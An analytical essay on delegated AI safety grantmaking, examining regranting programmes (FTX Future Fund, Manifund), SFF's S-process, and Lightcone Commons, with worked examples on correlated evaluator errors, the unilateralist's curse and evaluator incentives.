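A regrantor can also hedge against their own views being wrong. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to an organisation that mainly supports basic research. The regrantor thought some of this research was unlikely to prove useful but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than they expected.

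### The FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund launched in February 2022 by the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the first large programme. The fund covered threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), it explained that it was starting the programme because large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities. It initially invited 21 regrantors, gave them budgets that typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and asked them to spend the money within about six months.

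In its first public update, in June, FTX Future Fund (2022) listed regranting and an open call for applications as the main funding models it had tested. Manifund later reported that the fund considered regranting the most promising of its models. The programme was only about four months old in June, so the fund had almost no research results to go on and was judging how the process worked and how good the grants looked.

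By June, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, including regranting, the open call and other grants, according to a Reuters report cited in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. In November FTX collapsed and the fund shut down. Some grantees never received their money, and others feared having to pay it back. The regrantors had made separate decisions, but all their grants depended on one company, so delegation had not reduced the financial risk.

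### Manifund's record

By July 2026, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million through Manifund, in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of the grants and $2.0 million. That $2.0 million is about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, so even fully independent regrantors would have hedged very little of the field's money.

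In its review of 2023, Manifund rated the five regrantors with large budgets 7 out of 10 and the eleven with small budgets 8 out of 10. The anonymous donor judged halfway through that the grants were somewhat better than expected. But the well-known regrantors were busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Most of them made few grants until the last weeks of the year, when several spent the rest of their budgets at once. This late spending exceeded the programme's budget, so Manifund had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the exception. He made nine grants and got a larger budget as a result.

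This problem seems to have eased. In the latest cycle, regrantors made only about 13 percent of their grants by value in the last of the five quarters. But the money is still concentrated, with Neel Nanda and Joel Becker directing about 40 percent of the total. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund first announced for 2025 don't appear in the grant list. One is Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. Besiroglu's views probably differ more than most from those of the other regrantors. A funder that relies on regrantors for varied judgments should check which of them actually spend the money.

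In a second review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three successful grants and three that fitted the programme less well. Richardson had just joined Manifund and described the verdicts as low-confidence. The poor fits were $200,000 to the forecasting organisation Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group, and $250,000 from Hendrycks for the Center for AI Safety's own project. Each was a large grant from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organisation. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, and Adam Gleave, who had made the SaferAI grant, still supported it.

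These reviews mostly cover whether a grant suited regranting, which is easier to judge than whether it made AI safer. Manifund acknowledges that it delegates because regrantors know more than it does, which also makes their decisions hard for it to assess. A funder who delegates for that reason cannot tell a good grantmaker from a persuasive one, at least until the grants produce results.

### The grant that started Timaeus

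Manifund's favourite example is the first funding for Timaeus, in August 2023. Four regrantors gave $143,200 for a six-month test of developmental interpretability, a research agenda that studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The researchers wanted to know whether phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training, explain much of that structure. They drew on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that few people in alignment knew.

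Hubinger gave $100,000 of the total. He had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at the training programme MATS and knew the work of others on the team. A donor could have known from public information that Hubinger was a good judge of alignment research, but not that this unknown team was worth backing. Richardson thinks the team answered its question favourably in later papers, and Hoogland says the money let the team start months earlier. The case therefore supports the claim about private knowledge.

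The project's funding is much weaker evidence of independent judgment, because the other three regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave only after Hubinger had contributed and published a recommendation. Kidd helps to run MATS, and Weinberg worked at Manifund. Richardson says that several regrantors backing one project is further evidence that it deserves funding, which would be true if they had found the team separately. If the four regrantors' errors were correlated at 0.5, their four opinions would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and if the other three copied Hubinger, the number would be close to 1.

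Richardson mentions in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that two alignment theorists from outside the programme, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, also endorsed the agenda. Their endorsement is better evidence because both pursue theoretical research of their own, so they may share fewer of the regrantors' errors.

Mentors also tend to be biased towards their students' plans, because they choose students who share their interests and then teach them what they think is important. Gleave's $10,500 grant for introductory material on singular learning theory also went to a former mentee. If each regrantor backs the people they trained, the programme will reproduce the regrantors' own views of alignment and be only as varied as those views.

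### Measuring success by later funding

In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund treats Timaeus as a start-up and argues that funding it repaid the whole regranting budget. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which got $160 million from Coefficient Giving. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20 percent of that, or $32 million, the early money grew 53-fold. The regrantors' share became $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that regranting had cost in total.

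The 20 percent is a guess, and the conclusion fails if the right share is below about 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that donors bought the same fraction of the project in each year's funding round. A larger problem is that Richardson thinks the team would probably have got other funding without the regrant. The team wrote in its Manifund proposal that it had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed, another grant programme. If Richardson is right, the regrant gave the team a head start of a few months. That may have been well worth $143,200, but the regrant can't then be credited with a share of everything that followed.

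The measure could also make regrantors' errors more alike. Manifund suggests that donors look at who has made the best returns when deciding where to give. If returns depend on later grants from Coefficient Giving, a regrantor who backs a theory agenda that Coefficient Giving wrongly dislikes will show a total loss, while one who shares its taste will show high returns and get a larger budget. After a few rounds, the programme would consist of people who are good at predicting what the largest funder will support.

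Funders sometimes play "funder chicken", in which each waits for another to pay. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen remembers regrantors doing this with Timaeus, which they all thought was obviously good. One proposed solution is for a larger funder to repay whoever paid first, and Lightcone Commons already reimburses its fast grantors from the next round's allocation to the same project. This removes the reason to wait, but it has the same problem, because it rewards early funders for choosing what the later evaluators will like.

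### How often regrantors and other funders back the same projects

Manifund's grant list can be used to partially test whether regrantors choose projects independently. In the latest cycle, regrantors supported 88 projects, and the 25 with more than one regrantor got about 64 percent of the money. Chen often adds a small sum to other people's grants, but even if Chen isn't counted as a second backer, projects with more than one regrantor got about half the money.

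Forethought, which researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most money. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, all in February 2026, after Nanda had asked it to apply. A month later, four regrantors gave exactly $10,000 each to Transluce, a research organisation, which suggests that they coordinated or answered the same appeal. By contrast, 63 projects had a single backer, including a theoretical project on building world-models that received $40,000 and many that received small grants for travel or student research. Independent choice therefore mostly affected small projects, while the regrantors' larger sums tended to go to the same recipients.

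Some of this overlap is reasonable. An organisation may need more money than a single regrantor can give, and several people may have independently recognised good work. But the regrantors can read one another's published reasons, so the list can't show how many would have made the same choice alone.

For overlap with larger funders, no one appears to have published a count covering all 201 projects. Manifund's two reviews of individual grants discuss 11, and mention funding from Coefficient Giving (or Open Philanthropy, its earlier name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or the Long-Term Future Fund for six of them:

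| Project | Regrants | Larger funders | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | SFF, then Coefficient Giving | Regrant |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $38,000 | Coefficient Giving | Regrant |
| Neuronpedia, interpretability software | $2,500 | Long-Term Future Fund, SFF | Regrant |
| Shallow Review, 2024 edition | $9,000 | Open Philanthropy | Regrant |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | $335,000 | Open Philanthropy, SFF | Larger funders |
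| Epoch AI benchmark | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy, SFF | Larger funders |

In four of the six cases, regrantors funded the recipient before any larger funder did, but about 74 percent of the money went to the two organisations that larger funders already supported. This is partly because new projects need less. Manifund chose most of these examples as successes, and a project is more likely to be counted as a success if it later attracts a large funder. The share of all regrant recipients with larger backers could therefore be much lower than in these six cases.

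The order of grants matters because the first may lead to a later one. Open Philanthropy learned of the Shallow Review's request through Manifund's own post about it. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the public regrant helped Timaeus win its $455,000 from SFF that autumn. The 2023 budgets of the regrantors Manifund chose also came mainly from an SFF grant, so SFF had probably paid for part of Timaeus's first funding. When two funders support the same project in this way, it isn't evidence that they reached the same opinion independently. A lack of overlap doesn't show that they disagree either, since the larger funder may never have seen the project or may have thought it too small.

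A full count is feasible with Trace, a database that Manifund (2026) compiles from the published grants of all these funders, but the count would still miss some overlap. Coefficient Giving's public list omits the $160 million grant to Resolution, and 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in the period covered by Bergal and colleagues asked it not to report on their grants. Many regrants are also listed under the names of projects that later became organisations with different names.

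A better test of independence would use proposals that one funder refused before another decided on them. Manifund's unfunded proposals are public too, so someone could follow them up after a few years to see whether regrantors and large funders had overlooked the same kinds of work.

Programmes also share evaluators. Before they became regrantors, Gleave and Hubinger worked on the grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021), and Thomas Larsen worked on its 2023 report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the Epoch grant, had helped run the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Richard Ngo is both a regrantor and an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. A project that all these funders reject may therefore have been rejected by fewer people than it seems.

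### The unilateralist's curse

Regranting is especially exposed to the unilateralist's curse because any regrantor can fund a harmful project alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the problem, consider a group of well-meaning people who each have a noisy estimate of an action's value and can each take that action without the others. The action happens if the most optimistic person thinks it is worthwhile. That person's estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that the top-scoring agenda's is, so the group acts too often even though nobody in it is reckless.

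Suppose each of 22 regrantors has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9²² = 0.90

With the 13 regrantors Manifund counts in its latest cycle, the figure is 75 percent. These figures assume that every regrantor considers the project, which is plausible when the proposal is public and the applicants keep asking after a refusal.

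The Epoch benchmark may be one such case. Richardson worried that it might speed up AI capabilities, because developers can train models on the problems in a new benchmark. Aschenbrenner was the only regrantor backing it, and outsiders couldn't check the proposal because it was confidential. Richardson also acknowledged that people disagree about whether such work is harmful. The Timaeus proposal also carried some risk of advancing capabilities, but it disclosed this risk and set aside part of the money to study it.

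Requiring a second signature is the most obvious remedy, but it also stops good projects that few people understand. The table compares the harmful project with a good but obscure one that each regrantor has a 5 percent chance of recognising.

| Rule for 22 regrantors | Harmful project gets funded | Obscure good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 90% | 68% |
| Two must agree | 66% | 30% |
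| Three must agree | 38% | 9% |
| All follow one shared opinion | 10% | 5% |

Under these assumptions, a second signature removes about a quarter of the risk and more than half of the benefit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest other ways to reduce the curse. Members of the group can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each can treat being the only supporter as a sign that they have overestimated the project. Or they can defer to the group, for example by following a majority or a chosen decision-maker.

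Regrantors who share evidence keep the most independence if they write down their own opinions first, but people who talk regularly will still come to think alike. When others haven't funded a project, a regrantor needs to know why before treating that as evidence against it. Manifund tells regrantors to look for projects that large funders haven't noticed, and adds that Coefficient Giving sometimes declines a project only because of the risk to its reputation. Neither reason suggests that the project is bad. If regrantors instead relied on caution alone, each would have to cut their chance of error from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent to bring the chance that anyone in the group errs down to 10 percent. Deferring to a majority would return the decision to a committee.

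A reviewer who can block grants for being harmful but not for being unpromising may be a better compromise. Suppose this reviewer catches half of the harmful projects and wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones. The harmful project's chance of funding falls to 45 percent, while the obscure good project's falls only to 61 percent. But one person's idea of harm would then apply to every grant. Giving every regrantor a veto would be much worse, because if each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, 90 percent of good projects would be blocked.

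SFF tried a weaker version in 2026, when it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Their advice wasn't binding, but they might have noticed a danger that SFF's own evaluators had missed.

Most regrants could do little damage. A student's trip to a conference needs no second opinion, but research that might speed up AI capabilities or reveal how to make a weapon does. A programme could let regrantors act alone on ordinary projects and require a review only for dangerous kinds of work. That would protect their independence where it carries the least risk, though whoever draws up the list of dangerous work could still shut out an agenda that any regrantor would otherwise have been free to fund.

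## The S-process and other ways of dividing a budget among evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method between regranting, in which one person decides alone, and a committee, which has to reach a joint decision. Each evaluator controls part of the budget, but a computer program coordinates their spending, and the evaluators discuss the grants before the funder finalizes them.

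### How the S-process works

The name is short for "simulation process", because the evaluators can see which grants their current opinions would produce and then change their minds. Combining the description by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) with details from the 2021 round, the steps are:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the applicant's funding grows. In 2021 three numbers defined a curve: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.
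2. The program takes turns on the evaluators' behalf. At each turn it gives a small sum, $1,000 in 2021, to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The grant moves the applicant further along everyone's curves, so its next dollar is worth less to all of them.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs.
4. The evaluators look at the simulated grants, vote on which topics to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
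5. The funder can still adjust the final amounts.

Only one evaluator's ranking matters at each turn. If eleven of twelve evaluators think an agenda is worthless, the twelfth can still spend a full share on it. The program also doesn't account for how strongly the others object, since evaluators give a project nothing whether they find it dull or dangerous.

When evaluators split the cost of a project they all favor, each has more money left for unusual choices. Suppose three evaluators with $3 million each all rank the same $3 million project first. If they take turns funding it, each pays $1 million and has $2 million left for projects that the other two may dislike. SFF accordingly warns that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion. An evaluator who backs one project has less money for the next, whereas the lone high scores in Wang's golden-ticket study didn't use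 up any budget.

### Averaging compared with separate budgets

Suppose a funder has $9 million and three evaluators, A, B and C. A and B think agenda X does 10 units of good per million dollars and agenda Y does 2. C thinks X does 1 and Y does 8. Returns are constant.

If the funder averages the ratings, X gets 7 and Y gets 4, so X receives all the money. If each evaluator has $3 million to spend, A and B give theirs to X and C gives theirs to Y, so X receives $6 million and Y receives $3 million. The table shows how much good each method does, depending on who is right.

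| Who is right | Best possible | Highest average | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, because A and B share an error | 72 | 9 | 30 |
| A and B, because C is simply wrong | 90 | 90 | 66 |

When A and B share an error, equal budgets reduce the loss from 63 units under averaging to 42. When C is wrong, equal budgets lose 24 units that averaging would have saved. Equal budgets therefore do more expected good than averaging only if there is at least a 53 percent chance that A and B are the ones mistaken. Above that point, as in Landsburg's argument, the funder would do even better by giving everything to Y.

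Insuring with equal budgets gives up less, though, when evaluators share errors. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely at the start and each evaluator had a 30 percent chance of choosing the wrong one. If A and B judged independently, C has a 30 percent chance of being right, and equal budgets give up 10.5 units on average. If B only copied A, the funder has one opinion on each side, so C has a 50 percent chance of being right, and equal budgets give up 1.5 units on average.

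With logarithmic returns, the choice of method matters much less. Dividing the money in proportion to the average ratings gives X $5.7 million, while separate budgets still give it $6 million. The best amount is $5.9 million if A and B judged independently and $4.7 million if B copied A. Both methods therefore give X too much if B copied A, because they count the same opinion twice.

A funder using the S-process can correct this by giving A and B $2.25 million each and C $4.5 million. But the funder has to know that A and B think alike, and their agreement on X doesn't prove that. No division of the budget helps if C has the same bias.

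Open Philanthropy used a third method. In 2019 its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of staff and outside advisers, began setting the size of grants to several organisations, including MIRI. Members discussed the organisations and voted on how to divide a budget, and Open Philanthropy appears to have averaged their votes.

Averaging proposed grants is different from averaging ratings. In the example, A and B would each vote to give X all $9 million and C would vote to give it all to Y, so the average vote is $6 million to X and $3 million to Y, the same as with separate budgets. Averaging votes and separate budgets give different results when only one person wants to fund a small team. If C thinks a new team needs $1 million and the others would give it nothing, the average vote is $333,000, which may be too little to start work. With a separate $3 million budget, C could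 give the whole million. C could also get the team its million by voting for $3 million, but then C's vote would no longer show how much C thinks the team needs.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown quickly. Its S-process recommended $9.2 million in the second half of 2023, not counting a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reported recommendations of $19.0 million, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported $34.3 million.

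The 2025 round had twelve evaluators: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track (for work against concentrations of power), and three in the Fairness Track (for work that uses AI to help disadvantaged people). SFF also created a simulated thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone else's.

| Track | Planned | Recommended | Per evaluator | Grants it contributed to |
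|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12M | $15.0M | $2.5M | 60 |
| Freedom | $2–4M | $14.0M | $4.7M | 71 |
| Fairness | $2–4M | $1.8M | $0.6M | 21 |
| Synthetic Mean | no figure | $3.6M | none | 31 |

The round produced 88 grants with a median of about $240,000, and the ten largest made up 38 percent of the money. The largest, $2.0 million, went to the AI Futures Project. About $9.7 million of the total was matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient also raises money elsewhere, so those grants depend partly on the judgment of donors outside the process.

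The simulated average evaluator divided its money noticeably differently. It put 42 percent into three organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave nothing to MIRI, which received $1.6 million from the people whose evaluations it averaged. Some applicants may have received nothing from it only because an enthusiast had already met their needs. Still, SFF is in effect using both methods from the example at once, with about a tenth of the money allocated by the average.

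Two grants went ahead despite public objections from evaluators. At least two evaluators disowned the $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, and at least one disowned the $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. In 2021 the rules had let any evaluator keep a grant off the public list, but not block the grant itself. The evaluators unanimously agreed to give up this power, partly because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every listed grant.

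For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned the same three tracks, with budgets totaling $14–28 million, but it recommended roughly $63 million, more than twice the top of that range. There were again twelve evaluators, so the average amount per evaluator rose from about $2.9 million to $5.3 million. A mistake by one evaluator, or a mistake they share, therefore affects more money than before. SFF also announced rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement with their own specialist evaluators, but these don't add any new evaluators of alignment research.

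### Whether the tracks judge independently

Evaluators in each of the three tracks could fund any eligible application. In 2025 they funded applications from other tracks so often that SFF considered the distinction less meaningful. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $14 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million in total.

The grants differ a lot between tracks. If each track's spending is expressed as percentages of its own total, the Main and Freedom tracks overlap by 32 percent, so about two thirds of one track's money would have to move to match the other's allocation. The overlap is 10 percent between Main and Fairness and 7 percent between Freedom and Fairness.

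These figures probably make the tracks look more independent than they are. When one evaluator funds a project, the others have less reason to, so two evaluators with the same opinion of a project can give it very different amounts. Conflict-of-interest rules have a similar effect. MIRI received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the Main Track's six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help lead MIRI and so couldn't fund it.

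The overlap is greater for alignment agendas. By a rough count, nine of the 88 grants, worth $2.1 million, went to small groups or individuals doing mainly theoretical or conceptual alignment research, such as John Wentworth and Timaeus. The Main Track supported eight of them, the Freedom Track all nine, and the Fairness Track none. The nine received 5 percent of the Main Track's money and 7 percent of the Freedom Track's.

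So the evaluators in the two larger tracks took a similar view of theory, whether because of shared knowledge or shared bias. The Fairness Track's evaluators seem to differ most from the others. They favoured projects such as a responsible AI lab at Cornell University. But they directed only 5 percent of the money, and they didn't necessarily pass over alignment theory because they thought it was bad, since their $600,000 was meant for fairness.

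All the tracks also chose from the same applications. More than 95 percent of those evaluated in past rounds had first received a fast grant from one of SFF's Speculators. Evaluators can add applications that no Speculator supported, but they rarely do. If no Speculator supports an unfashionable agenda, its chances of funding are little better with three tracks than with one.

Tallinn does try to vary the evaluators. In 2021, the selection method favoured a range of perspectives, mixed newcomers with people who had served before, and included some randomness. If the list of candidates is varied, this can make evaluators less likely to share a bias, which adding tracks cannot do.

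### Discussion, time pressure and lobbying

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has been an SFF evaluator four times. The first was in 2021, when six evaluators allocated $9.6 million. Mowshowitz doesn't identify as an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with the movement, but found that most of the other evaluators thought within its framework. Most of the money went to organisations that openly presented themselves as part of effective altruism, even though SFF has no formal tie to it.

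Mowshowitz tried to explain these disagreements in the meetings and felt that the central points mostly didn't get across. This supports separate budgets, because a dissenter who can't persuade a committee can still fund something. But one dissenter among six controls only about a sixth of the money, and the rest still reflects whatever the other five have in common.

The discussions changed some grants: evaluators were initially ready to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of those ended up with nothing. This helps protect against the unilateralist's curse, which the algorithm alone makes worse. But because discussion works through persuasion, it can also remove a good project that only one person understands. A funder could see how far discussion made opinions converge by comparing the evaluators' first and last curves, both of which evaluators are free to publish.

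When evaluators are short of time, their errors also become more alike. In 2021, usually only one person investigated an applicant, and only briefly, while the other evaluators relied on that work, on earlier funding decisions or on general reputation. Some six- or seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little investigation.

The time pressure was worse by 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that each SFF evaluator had a nominal 30 hours to review more than 200 applications, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". That is less than nine minutes per application, even with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz has always spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time despite already knowing many of the applicants. Applicants whom the evaluators don't know are at a greater disadvantage, and alignment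 researchers with unfamiliar agendas are more likely to be among them.

Applicants can also sway all the evaluators in the same direction by asking for more money. In 2021 the default curve fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one, and evaluators often set that endpoint at the amount the applicant requested. Suppose evaluators fund a project until the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. A team that asks for $100,000 would get $50,000, while an identical team that asks for $1 million would get $500,000. Evaluators can adjust for this, but Mowshowitz thought they hadn't adjusted nearly enough. Averaging their curves would not remove the error, because they all see the same request.

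Personal lobbying is harder to observe. Evaluators met applicants during the 2021 round, and people with insider friends were more likely to know how to apply and to get the benefit of the doubt. Mowshowitz worries that controlling more money could spoil an evaluator's friendships and sources of information, but says this hasn't happened at SFF. Evaluators can get some protection by staying anonymous, as three of the twelve did in 2025.

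### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, launched a platform that lets any large donor use a version of the S-process. Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, had helped build SFF's software and served as an evaluator alongside Mowshowitz in 2021.

As Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can also rank projects, or they can rank evaluators and have their money allocated according to those evaluators' lists. Funders see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money. They can withdraw until the round is final, and nobody can veto anyone else's grant.

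Participants who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $6 million and the other $3 million, and both want a project to receive $900,000 in total, they pay $600,000 and $300,000. If one would stop funding the project at a total of $100,000 and the other at $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the one with the higher limit pays the remaining $50,000.

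This solves much, but not all, of the problem of funders waiting for one another. In the first case, the smaller funder could pretend to have no interest in the project, let the larger one pay the full $900,000, and keep $300,000 for something else. Mowshowitz says that anyone who games the system like this will be obvious to the others. That is plausible when a few dozen people know one another, but less so if the platform attracts many new donors.

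Several changes from SFF could make judgments more independent. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so a specialist in alignment theory can spend all their time on theory. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied, and no application needs a Speculator's support first. But by default, all the other evaluators and funders can see each evaluator's ranking. Someone who hasn't studied a project can copy the ranking of someone who has, which can start an information cascade.

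The funders and evaluators also overlap with those of SFF and other programmes. Habryka's provisional list of funders for the first round totalled about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, SFF's original backer, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. It also included about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose head, Caleb Parikh, was one of the evaluators. Two other evaluators, Mowshowitz and Soares, also evaluate for SFF.

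Lightcone Commons had decided on its first round of grants by mid-November. Those grants haven't had time to produce research, so it's too early to tell whether the evaluators chose well.

### Paying evaluators by the money they attract

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 percent. If $20 million passed through 15 evaluators, they would earn an average of about $27,000 each. Habryka expects a new evaluator to need at least 60 to 80 hours for a first round, so someone who worked only that long could earn more than $300 an hour. That is enough to attract busy experts, who often had too little reason to spend time on the small budgets in regranting programmes.

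The fee would reward accuracy if funders could recognise it. They can watch evaluators debate, read their reasons and notice careless mistakes. But nobody will know for years which alignment agendas were valuable, so funders have to decide whom to trust on other grounds. Habryka says that discussion helps funders see how closely an evaluator's priorities match their own, and that evaluators who don't take part in it will probably direct less money.

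In the earlier example, theory deserves 60 points and a biased funder scores it at 45. If one evaluator scores theory at 60 and another at 45, the second will seem to this funder to have better judgment, and so will receive more money and a larger fee. Neither evaluator has to be dishonest for this to happen. Over several rounds, the accurate evaluator may lose interest or start to emphasise projects that funders already like.

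Some funders look for disagreement. According to Habryka, Tallinn has historically recruited people with very different worldviews and given them a lot of freedom. A funder like that would pay an unusual evaluator well, so the fee would encourage variety. Many evaluators also have other jobs and public reputations, which may matter more to them than a few thousand dollars.

Under the 2 percent rule, an evaluator earns nothing extra for being independent. A funder that wants independent advice could separate pay from influence by offering evaluators a fixed fee for each round. It could also reserve part of its budget for an evaluator whose conclusions it doubts but whose reasoning it respects. The variance formula supports this, because independent errors can make up for lower individual accuracy.

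A fee on grants also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending. SFF's 2021 evaluators could recommend saving money for later rounds, and Mowshowitz thought any one of them would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if given all of it. With a 2 percent commission, returning $3 million would have cost that evaluator $60,000.
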